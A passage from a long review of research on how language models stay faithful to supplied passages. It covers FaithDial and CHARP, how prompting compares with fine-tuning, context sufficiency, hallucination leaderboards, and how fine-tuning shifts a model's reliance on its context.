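|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15.5 | 0.3% | 80.5 |
| Last turn | All | 15.0 | 0.6% | 78.2 |
| All | Last turn | 14.3 | 0.3% | 81.1 |
| Last turn | Last turn | 14.3 | 0.2% | 81.3 |
| All | None | 13.1 | 0.0% | 82.1 |
| None | None | 12.7 | 0.0% | 83.9 |

The Critic flagged no replies from models that were not given the user's question. Their replies were also the closest in meaning to the passage, as measured by BERTScore. Keeping only the last turn worsened results very little on any measure.

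Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the models ignore the conversation, but the table supports a slightly weaker claim. Removing the last turn reduced the overlap with human replies, so the model was using that turn to some extent. Also, if few replies in FaithDial depend on earlier turns, even a model that can use those turns would gain little from them in this test.

### A question about bakeries

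The researchers therefore wrote conversations in which the earlier turns matter. Their test set, also called CHARP, has 1,080 examples adapted from FaithDial's validation data, each in a hard and an easy version. Each passage contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In the easy version, the last message contains everything the model needs to tell them apart, whereas the hard version also requires the earlier turns.

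In one example, the user mentions early on that her sister works as a baker for Ladurée in France. Some turns later she wonders whether her sister could work in a different country with great opportunities for bakers. The passage gives the number of bakeries in France (34,000) and in Germany (about 10,000), and describes bread as important in German cooking. The right answer is Germany, because the sister already works in France. In the easy version, the user asks about a country "other than France".

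FLAN-T5, fine-tuned on FaithDial, replied to the hard version with the number of bakeries in each country. The whole reply was consistent with the passage, but half of it was about the country the sister would be leaving, and none of it suggested a move.

Annotators used a checklist to sort the replies into one correct type and six incorrect types. The table gives a possible reply to the bakery question for each type.

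| Label | Type of reply | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Properly answers the user | She could try Germany, where bread is a big part of the cuisine. |
| W1 | Answers, but adds information from outside the passage | She could try Germany, which is famous for its pretzels. |
| W2 | Repeats the whole passage, including the irrelevant part | France has about 34,000 bakeries and Germany about 10,000. |
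| W3 | Claims not to know, then repeats some or all of the passage | I don't know, but Germany has about 10,000 bakeries. |
| W4 | Repeats only the irrelevant part | France has about 34,000 bakeries. |
| W5 | Combines the facts wrongly | Germany has about 34,000 bakeries. |
| W6 | Is wrong in some other way | Your sister should open a shoe shop. |

On the hard version, only 10% of FLAN-T5's replies and 13% of GODEL's were correct. Yet the Critic flagged 0.6% of GODEL's replies and 16.0% of the annotators' correct replies. A model that gave the annotators' replies would therefore have a measured hallucination rate about 27 times GODEL's.

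This happens because the Critic compares the response with the passage. "She could try moving to Germany" refers to a sister and a possible move that aren't in the passage, while a response that lists bakery numbers contains only information from the passage.

### Faithful replies that do not answer

Ghaddar and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on FaithDial and separately prompted the original model with three examples from the same dataset. They gave the same kind of prompt to Mixtral, a larger open model from the French company Mistral, and to ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version. The prompt prohibited any information that was not in the passage. These are the human results for the hard version, in percent of replies:

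| | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B, 3-shot | Mixtral, 3-shot | ChatGPT, 3-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (C1) | 27 | 13 | 64 | 56 |
| Answers, but adds information (W1) | 0 | 37 | 14 | 13 |
| Repeats the whole passage (W2) | 35 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Claims not to know (W3) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Repeats the irrelevant part (W4) | 19 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Combines facts wrongly (W5) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
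| Wrong in another way (W6) | 1 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| **Added, wrongly combined or otherwise wrong (W1 + W5 + W6)** | **6** | **78** | **27** | **34** |

The fine-tuned model had by far the fewest replies with added or wrong information, at 6%, but it answered less than half as many questions correctly as Mixtral or ChatGPT. Of its replies, 67% fell into the three types that mostly recite the passage, compared with 9% or 10% for each prompted model. Such replies rarely contain unsupported claims, so most of them count as successes on a measure of faithfulness.

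Training on FaithDial encourages a model to recite the passage. In the training data the passage usually suits the turn, so the best prediction is a paraphrase of all of it. When the passage doesn't answer the question, the editors' rule was to admit ignorance and present the passage anyway. The fine-tuned Llama did this in 13% of its replies to the hard version, even though the answer was always available, and in 7% of its replies to the easy one. It seems to have needed the history to identify the passage as relevant.

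Whether fine-tuning helped Llama depends on how we count W1 replies. Under the strict checklist, which counts them as wrong, the share of correct replies doubled from 13% to 27%. But W1 replies answer the user's question, and their fault is an extra detail that may well be true. If we count them as good answers, the prompted Llama succeeded 50% of the time and the fine-tuned one still 27%. The first comparison suits a company that can't accept any statement from outside its documents. Someone who wants to know where a baker could move would probably prefer the prompted model, although a third of its replies were badly wrong.

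### Method, training data or model size?

Only the two Llama columns compare fine-tuning with prompting on the same model. The differences between them are very large, which is good evidence that fine-tuning on FaithDial reduces additions and increases recital. However, some of the gap may come from different decoding methods. The paper describes beam search for its fine-tuned models, but the prompted models used sampling at a temperature of 1.0 with no tokens excluded. This setting allows improbable words and could account for some of the prompted Llama's 32% in the last category of errors.

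The effect of the training data is harder to isolate because the study fine-tuned models only on FaithDial. Fine-tuning a model on the uncorrected dialogues would have shown whether the corrections caused models to recite the supplied text or whether fine-tuning on this kind of conversation does so in general. Alghisi and colleagues' results point to the second explanation, since their models copied heavily from the passage after fine-tuning on the original, uncorrected Wizard of Wikipedia. Training on examples with distracting facts might prevent the problem altogether, but the study used CHARP only as a test set.

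The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. With the same instruction and the same number of examples, the correct share was 13% for Llama-2-7B and 64% for Mixtral. Mixtral is several times larger, but size may not be the only cause, because it is also newer and was trained differently. Nobody in the study fine-tuned Mixtral or ChatGPT on FaithDial. A fine-tuned Mixtral might have kept its ability to pick the right fact and made fewer additions, or it might have started to recite like the others. The gap between 27% and 64% therefore can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

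The easy version helps to show what the fine-tuned models had lost. If their main problem was that they ignored earlier turns, they should do well when the last message contains everything they need. They did not:

| Model | Correct, easy version | Correct, hard version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, fine-tuned | 23% | 10% | 13 points |
| GODEL, fine-tuned | 21% | 13% | 8 points |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 36% | 27% | 9 points |
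| Llama-2-7B, 3-shot | 26% | 13% | 13 points |
| Mixtral, 3-shot | 71% | 64% | 7 points |
| ChatGPT, 3-shot | 66% | 56% | 10 points |

The prompted models lost about as many points on the hard version as the fine-tuned ones did. The fine-tuned models were already failing on the easy version, mostly by reciting facts that the last message had made irrelevant. Ghaddar and colleagues describe the side effect of FaithDial as a failure to use the conversation history. The figures fit better with a failure to select the relevant facts from the passage, whether the clue to what is relevant is in an earlier turn or in the question itself.

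### Better ways to score these dialogues

Since the Critic doesn't take the conversation as input, Ghaddar and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. They gave it the history, the passage, the correct human reply and the reply to judge, and asked it to apply the same checklist. It agreed closely with the annotators, with a kappa of 0.89 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. Its main mistake was putting false claims of ignorance and wrongly combined facts into the last category.

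The human labels were a solid basis for this comparison. On a random sample of 64 examples from each version, kappa among three annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the model. But GPT-4 was given the correct reply. It might do worse in ordinary use, where a judge has to work out which fact the user needed without seeing the correct reply.

On the FaithDial conversations from which CHARP was made, the Critic also flagged far more replies from the prompted models (29.1% of Mixtral's and 55.2% of ChatGPT's) than from the fine-tuned Llama (2.0%). Annotators noticed that Mixtral and ChatGPT often paraphrased the passage, and Ghaddar and colleagues think the Critic misclassified some of these paraphrases as hallucinations. A comparison of prompting and fine-tuning that relied on the Critic would therefore exaggerate the advantage of fine-tuning.

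Later researchers have also scored replies against the conversation. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a version of Anthropic's Claude as a judge, which accepts a statement from a FaithDial reply if either the passage or the dialogue history supports it. Under that rule, the baker's sister would not count as a hallucination. The same prompt counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination, so its rates measure something different from the Critic's.

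Lewis and colleagues measured how much the conversation history helps their checker, VISTA, on FaithDial. Its accuracy was 81.7% when it used the earlier turns to split a reply into claims and 77.2% when it did not, probably because a claim such as "he was born there" makes no sense alone. Giving the checking step a list of claims from earlier turns made no difference overall, since most replies in FaithDial depend only on the current passage.

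They also had three linguistics students relabel 227 turns from FaithDial and three other test sets. The students disagreed with the original label on 26.4% of the turns, usually because they found unsupported content that the original annotators had accepted. That figure covers all four test sets, so it is not an error rate for FaithDial alone. But FaithDial's labels probably contain errors of this kind, and the dataset is still in use, for instance in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), which compares ways of choosing the next word.

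### Choosing between ready-made replies

*CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to CHARP that needs no judge. Annotators added five wrong replies to each example. One states the irrelevant fact from the passage, another states a fact that the passage does not contain, and the rest are well-known facts or common expressions. The test computes the probability a model assigns to each of the six replies and counts a success if the correct one ranks first. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

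The open models tested had up to 72 billion parameters, and the best scored only about 50%. They dated from 2024 or earlier, and the test did not include leading commercial models, so current systems may do much better. By far the most common mistake was choosing the irrelevant fact from the passage. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did this on 33% of the hard examples, and Llama-2-7B without chat training did it on 61%.

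None of these models had been fine-tuned on FaithDial, to which the earlier study attributed such errors. Many models therefore seem to have trouble selecting the right fact even without this fine-tuning, which may worsen the problem rather than cause it.

The two tests measure slightly different things, however. Mixtral put the correct reply first in 46% of the hard examples with only an instruction, and in 50% with three worked examples added, but 64% of the replies it wrote itself were correct. The models also almost never preferred the reply with a fact from outside the passage (1% or less in the published breakdown), while prompted Llama-2-7B added such information to 37% of the replies it wrote itself. A model may rate an unsupported reply as unlikely and still add unsupported details when it writes freely.

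## How prompted models behave with supplied knowledge

The results on CHARP suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, but a developer who has already chosen a model can still change the prompt. They can forbid outside knowledge, allow the model to say that the answer is missing, include examples, or change the amount and order of the supplied knowledge. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these changes much better than others.

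### Telling the model to use only the passages

Bal and Puhan, who compared five ways of retrieving biomedical passages, credit their prompt with keeping the answers faithful. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer using only the retrieved documents, cite a numbered document for each claim, and reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents fell short.

The five methods retrieved passages of quite different quality. Contextual precision, which measures how much of the retrieved text is relevant, ranged from 0.671 to 0.852, and contextual recall, which measures how much of the needed information was retrieved, ranged from 0.775 to 0.887. But faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. Bal and Puhan conclude that a well-designed prompt can keep a model faithful even when passage quality varies.

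The experiment can't show this, because every condition used the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini might have scored just as well if simply asked to answer the question. The score penalises only contradictions, so a model could add facts from memory without losing points, even though the prompt forbids it. GPT-4o-mini also judged its own answers.

Bal and Puhan describe GPT-4o-mini's answers in the run without any passages as coherent but generically biomedical. If that run used the same prompt, the model often failed to follow it, since with no documents it should have reported insufficient evidence every time. This suggests that the prompt was weaker than they assume.

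A better design would test two prompts, one with the grounding rules and one without, with both good and poor passages. If the rules protect against poor retrieval, poor passages should reduce faithfulness mainly when the rules are missing. The study's six conditions cost about $11 in API fees, so a run without the rules would have added roughly $2.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

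A prompt that allows the model to decline is useful only if the model can detect when the answer is missing from the context. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$.

A context is sufficient if it gives a definite answer to the question, even a false one. A page that misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year is still sufficient for the question of when the tower opened. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

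The definition needs no reference answer, so a deployed system can apply it before replying. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and tested several automatic raters on them. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes out the steps needed to reach an answer, checks each against the context and then gives a verdict. It matched the human labels 93.0% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87.0% without it. Checking whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the context matched 80.9% of the time, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. Because there were only 115 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the best rater runs from about 87% to 96%.

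The table shows what five models did on these questions, in percent. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
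| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

When the answer was missing from the context, the models still answered 27% to 50% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 of these questions and got 21 wrong, while GPT-4o answered 20 and got 8 wrong. All the models are from 2024. The questions were deliberately hard, and their contexts often mentioned the right person or place without giving the answer.

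Joren and colleagues call the wrong answers hallucinations, but they checked answers against a reference answer, not the passages, so a lucky guess counts as correct. A strict test of faithfulness would also count most of the right answers in the "insufficient" columns as unsupported, which would put Gemini 1.5 Pro's hallucination rate closer to 50% than to 40%.

A system that declined to answer whenever the automatic rater found the context insufficient would also lose correct answers. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 83.4% of the time with sufficient context and still 49.5% of the time without it. Some of these questions have only two possible answers, and for others the model could fill a gap from its training. The rater also makes mistakes.

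Joren and colleagues therefore combine the rater's verdict with the model's estimate of its confidence. A logistic regression uses both to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and the system declines to answer if that risk exceeds a threshold the developer sets. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. It gave no advantage over confidence alone for Gemma on Musique, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time overall.

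The filter works outside the prompt, so the study does not measure the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt that permits refusal. Claude gave the fewest wrong answers when the context was sufficient, but it also declined 11.1% of the questions it could have answered. A test of such a prompt should therefore report results for questions both with and without sufficient context.

### Worked examples

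The clearest evidence on including examples in the prompt comes from models that check text. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave language models a news article and a summary and asked whether the summary contained hallucinations. The data came from FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten summaries each, all labelled by people. In their method, FaithJudge, the prompt also includes the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors marked and explained.

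The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries the judge caught and the share of faithful summaries it passed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Best prompt without examples | With nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
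| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six models improved by 9 to 15 points, but the smaller Llama did not improve. With more examples, the judges caught more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms.

The choice of examples probably explains much of the gain. All nine are about the same article the judge is reviewing, so they point it to the details that other models got wrong. A company answering new questions from its own documents will rarely have nine annotated answers to each question, and examples about other articles might help much less.

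Spotting an error in someone else's text is also different from avoiding it in one's own. Three worked examples helped Mixtral only slightly in the multiple-choice test by Ghaddar and colleagues. Adding examples to an automatic checker may make replies more faithful than adding them to the prompt that generates the replies.

### How much text, and in what order

Supplying more passages makes it more likely that the answer is among them. *RAG-DIVE* (Brehme, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of documents in a system that answers questions about Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated the user and scored the answers.

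| Documents supplied | Faithfulness | Correctness | Contextual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Three documents did as well as ten, but a single document lowered faithfulness by 9 points. Although that document left out much of the needed information, 90% of the answers were correct, so the model seems to have used information from outside it. This weakens Bal and Puhan's suggestion that faithfulness hardly depends on retrieval. All five of their methods supplied ten passages, so they never tested a real shortage of information.

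The position of a fact in the input also affects how well models recall it. In the best-known pattern, called "lost in the middle", models recall material from the beginning and end of a long input much better than material from the middle. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes one common remedy, moving the most important documents to the beginning or end of the prompt.

It's less clear whether models make better use of the beginning or the end of the context. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) gave models contexts of only 50 short sentences, and their answers drew most on the first quarter and least on the last. Shuffling the sentences changed the distribution by only about 5%, so the pattern is unlikely to come from writers putting the important facts first. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that as the input grows towards the maximum a model can accept,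 the advantage of the beginning shrinks, while the advantage of the end remains.

The two results are compatible if prompt length determines whether models make better use of information at the start or the end. A developer might then put the key passage first in a short prompt and last in a very long one, but this needs testing on the model they are using, since the studies used different tasks.

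A fact's position in the input appears to affect mainly whether the model finds it. In the experiments on very long inputs, questions that required reasoning with a fact were about 10 points harder than questions that only required finding it, and both depended on position in the same way. Once a model had found the fact, position affected its reasoning much less, and for some models hardly at all.

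### Longer conversations

Most of these tests use a single question, but in a conversation the history becomes part of the supplied context and grows with every turn. Brehme and colleagues had their simulated user hold conversations of five and seven turns, with 100 conversations in each of ten runs. Average faithfulness was 0.94 over five turns and 0.93 over seven.

These averages cover whole conversations, so a decline towards the end could go unnoticed. If the first five turns scored the same in both sets, turns six and seven would average about 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94, allowing for rounding), which would be a mild decline at most. But the history was short compared with the documents, which came to as many as 40,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about conversations with very long histories.

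The researchers also removed the conversation history from the model's input. Their measure of forgetting, for which 0 is best, rose from 0.08 to 0.63, while faithfulness stayed at 0.93. The faithfulness score compares an answer only with the retrieved documents, so a model can lose track of the conversation without lowering the score. Keeping only the last three utterances restored normal results, at least with a user who asked short questions that mostly followed on from the previous one.

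One of their example conversations illustrates this kind of error. The user asks who directed the music video for Cardi B's song "Be Careful", then asks, "When was it released?" The system gives the release date of the song, 29 March 2018, although the video came out on 21 May. A passage about the song could fully support that answer, even though "it" refers to the video.

Conversation hurt performance far more in an industrial partner's system, which ran on a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Brehme and colleagues tested it with 500 separate questions and 100 five-turn conversations about documents from the same collection.

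| | Separate questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual recall | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Brehme and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the search, which used only the user's latest message, without the rewriting that helped Katsis and colleagues.

Yet 96% of the answers in the conversations were correct. If each answer was marked yes or no on both measures, as the paper describes, at least 35% were correct but not supported by the passages retrieved for that turn. Some of these probably came from the model's training, since the documents were from Wikipedia. Others may have repeated something from an earlier turn, which would be consistent with the supplied context as a whole. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so 0.61 probably makes the system appear to depart from what it was given more often than it did.

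### Rates for current models

Three public leaderboards measure how well prompted models keep to a document. Their figures are not interchangeable, because each uses different tasks and counts different failures.

For its leaderboard, Vectara asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and inference, and limits the summary to a fifth of the original length. HHEM, a detector that Vectara also sells, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count, but the leaderboard lists them separately so that readers can see when a model may have lowered its hallucination rate by declining hard articles.

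When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. The October 2026 rates that *GauntletScore* cites, 6.5% to 19.2%, are no lower overall, so models that are better in general are not obviously better at this task. Rates also rise with the length and technical difficulty of the article.

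Some of the differences could come from the detector. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, found that an open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of only 65.8% on whole summaries across four test sets. The commercial version is probably better. It wrongly flags at most 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, since it flags only 3.3% in total, but it might wrongly flag more summaries from models that write in a different style.

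FaithJudge's leaderboard covers 511 tasks, including summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. A response fails if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, finds a hallucination or if it is invalid, for example because it doesn't really summarise the article. The first published failure rates ranged from 7.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives a later selection, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate at 6.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7%, a difference of two responses.

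The tasks were chosen to be difficult, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The FaithBench articles are ones on which automatic detectors often disagreed, and for the other tasks Tamber and colleagues kept only inputs that had led at least one older model to hallucinate. The rate also depends heavily on the type of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 18 of the 72 FaithBench summaries but only 1 of 139 questions.

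Tamber and colleagues also had three models judge one another. The table shows how many of the 511 responses each judge counted as hallucinated.

| Model judged | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 (10.2%) | 31 (6.1%) | 71 (13.9%) |
| o3-mini-high | 64 (12.5%) | 29 (5.7%) | 94 (18.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 (20.5%) | 72 (14.1%) | 110 (21.5%) |

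None of the judges ranked itself first, so there is little sign of self-preference here. The rankings are fairly stable across judges, but the percentages vary. The rate for the same o3-mini-high responses ranges from 5.7% to 18.4%.

The third leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, reports the share of successful responses. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, its judges first check whether a response properly addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports it. It uses several judge models to limit the effect of any bias towards a judge's own model family. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples, the best of nine models scored 83.6%. The remaining 16.4% includes responses that were faithful but did not do what the user asked, so it is not a hallucination rate.

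The newer FACTS overall score, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), is the average of four tests. Only the grounding test measures agreement with a supplied document; the others cover images, web search and knowledge from training. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an overall score of 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest at the time. It highlighted gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro in search and in knowledge from training, but these gains are not evidence that the model keeps more closely to a supplied document.

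### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, do badly on one of these leaderboards and well on another. On Vectara's leaderboard, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10% at launch, well behind the small and fast Flash-Lite. In the later FaithJudge selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and a newer version of R1 (9.8%) came second and third, ahead of GPT-4o (15.9%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16.1%).

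The tasks may explain part of this. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, and a model that has reasoned at length about an article may be more likely to state a conclusion that the article only implies. Vectara's articles are also often longer. But both leaderboards compare models that differ in size, age and training as well as in whether they reason, so neither can isolate the effect of reasoning. That would require running the same model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off.

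*RecaLLM* (2026) comes closer by testing how accurately models retrieve a fact from their input before and after they reason. Accuracy falls after reasoning, a problem the paper calls "lost-in-thought". The reasoning lengthens the context, and much of it resembles the relevant passage closely enough to distract the model. To counter this, *RecaLLM* has the model copy the relevant text from its input while it reasons, with a constraint on word choice that makes the copy exact. Models trained to do this gained an average of 16 to 18 points on HELMET, a collection of long-context tests. HELMET mostly measures whether a model can find and use information, so the gain does not directly imply a lower hallucination rate.

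## Fine-tuning for faithful use of retrieved documents

Developers can also train a model to use retrieved documents by fine-tuning it on questions paired with passages and good answers. However, a model that can already answer many of the questions without the passages may learn to rely on its memory, and in several studies fine-tuning made answers worse. Results were better when researchers chose examples whose answers depended on the passage, or trained the model on unfaithful responses as well as faithful ones.

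### When the model already knows the answer

A training example might ask when the Eiffel Tower opened and supply a passage with the date. A model that learned the date in pre-training can give "1889" a high probability without using the passage, so the example teaches it little about using supplied text. If the question is instead about breakfast hours at a small hotel, the model can only find the answer in the passage.

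In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) call examples like the hotel question "context-critical" and those like the tower question "non-context-critical". To see how a mixture of the two affects a model, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on general collections of instructions and responses, such as TULU and Alpaca. During training, they repeatedly tested whether the models followed the input when it conflicted with knowledge from pre-training.

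| Test | Input | Response that follows the input |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Lives of 500 real people, with details changed | The changed detail |
| World facts | Invented passages about world events, with 400 questions | The passage's version |
| Quotations | An instruction to end a famous saying with a different word | "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" |

Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer to about 40% of the questions on world facts at the start of training on TULU. This share rose to almost 90% early in training and then gradually fell. On the quotations, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Goyal and colleagues report that, for the conflict tests as a whole, it rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%.

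The model's performance on the quotations peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, then fell. Its average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritize the context did not prevent it.

Training undid most of an early gain in how often the model followed its input, but the trained model's rate, about 35%, was still slightly higher than the pre-trained model's.

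Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause:

| Training data | Did reliance on the context still fall? |
|---|---|
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals (5% of the data), tested on capitals | Yes |
| Only the Alpaca examples that come with an input text (about 30%) | Yes |
| SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word | Yes |
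| Alpaca without the 25% of examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the context | Barely |
| SQuAD without the 25% of examples that were easiest to predict in this way | No |

Removing the capitals made no difference, so the model had not simply memorised the facts in the test. Removing the most predictable responses nearly eliminated the fall, which is good evidence that it came from examples the model can answer without reading the context.

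### Why reliance rises and then falls

Training changes a model most where it predicts badly. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the next-word loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. Some invented probabilities show how the balance between two examples can shift:

| Example | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel question | $p = 0.05$, push 0.95 | $p = 0.95$, push 0.05 |
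| Tower question | $p = 0.60$, push 0.40 | $p = 0.80$, push 0.20 |

Early in fine-tuning, the hotel question has more influence on the training updates, and the model learns to use the passage. Once it does this well, most of the remaining influence comes from the tower question, where the model can still improve by relying more on its memory.

Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its input is a context token, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". For the test, the context gives an answer $c$ that conflicts with the memorised answer $a$. After $t$ training steps, the model's preference for the context is

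$$M^{(t)} = \frac{p^{(t)}(c)}{p^{(t)}(c) + p^{(t)}(a)}.$$

They show that $M^{(1)} > M^{(0)}$ and $M^{(1)} > M^{(2)}$, so the preference rises after the first step and falls after the second. The proof requires a suitable learning rate and at least as many context-critical examples as non-critical ones. It also covers only one layer and two steps, so the filtering experiments are stronger evidence about real models.

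Two other studies link the use of context to the training examples. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that general instruction fine-tuning can make a model worse at using text from the user. Few examples in the three instruction datasets they examined depended on such text. When Wang and colleagues added a marker to those that did, the trained models improved on tasks that need the context. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained with supplied text used it more and relied less on stored knowledge than models trained without it. This is compatible with a fall in context use during training, because a model can end below its peak and still rely on context more than a model trained without it.

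The conflict tests probably exaggerate the practical effect, since their documents always contradict what the model would answer without them. Most retrieved passages about well-known facts agree with what the model would answer anyway, so the answer is the same whether or not the model uses them. The problem matters most when a document is newer than the model's training data, for instance after a company has changed its prices or its director.

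An obvious remedy is to add training passages that contradict the model's knowledge, so that answering from memory gives the wrong response. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses such passages to train models for retrieval. Goyal and colleagues enlarged Alpaca by 10% with examples containing swapped names. The model then did much better on the altered biographies but no better on the quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, even though SQuAD also tests reading from a passage. Adding 1% to TULU changed little.

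Training only the "query" and "key" weights, which control how the model distributes attention across its input, helped on the world facts but not on the other two tests. It could also lower scores on standard tests.

### Teaching new facts without a passage

Some developers fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, then ask it questions without supplying any text. Errors in this setting are also called hallucinations, but they have a different cause. Porwal, Prasath S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, used a dataset of 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably not in Llama-2-7B's pre-training data. They fine-tuned the chat version of that model and used GPT-4 to check its answers to test questions against reference answers.

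| GPT-4's label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 43.88% |
| Correct, with extra details | 37.75% |
| Wrong | 18.36% |

These percentages are consistent with 18 wrong answers out of 98. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, which helps explain the extra details.

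The study gives the model no passage, so it can't measure whether answers are faithful to one. It measures errors of fact and unnecessary detail, and its 18% can't be compared with a rate of context inconsistency. The study is better evidence against replacing retrieval with fine-tuning than against fine-tuning a model that also receives documents.

### Training with a misleading passage

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) aims to help a model cope with search results that include false information. Each of its 1,653 examples contains a question, a correct passage, a plausible but made-up passage, and an answer based only on the correct one. The material comes from legal documents, scientific papers, news and technical reports.

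The training uses the ordinary next-word loss, so anything new the model learns comes from the data. If $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer, the aim is to bring

$$P(a \mid q, d_{\text{correct}}, d_{\text{fictitious}}) \quad \text{close to} \quad P(a \mid q, d_{\text{correct}}),$$

so that the model answers as if the made-up passage were absent.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 steps of 64 examples each. GPT-4o then judged whether each test answer was correct and relied only on the correct passage. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2% (from 127 to 162 of what appear to be 165 answers). The model had the same instruction to use only the supplied information before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning improved on prompting alone. A second version, which marked passage boundaries with tags, improved from 78.8% to 97.0%.

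The paper does not compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on correct passages alone, so some of the gain may come from learning the format or style of the answers. No human judges checked the result.

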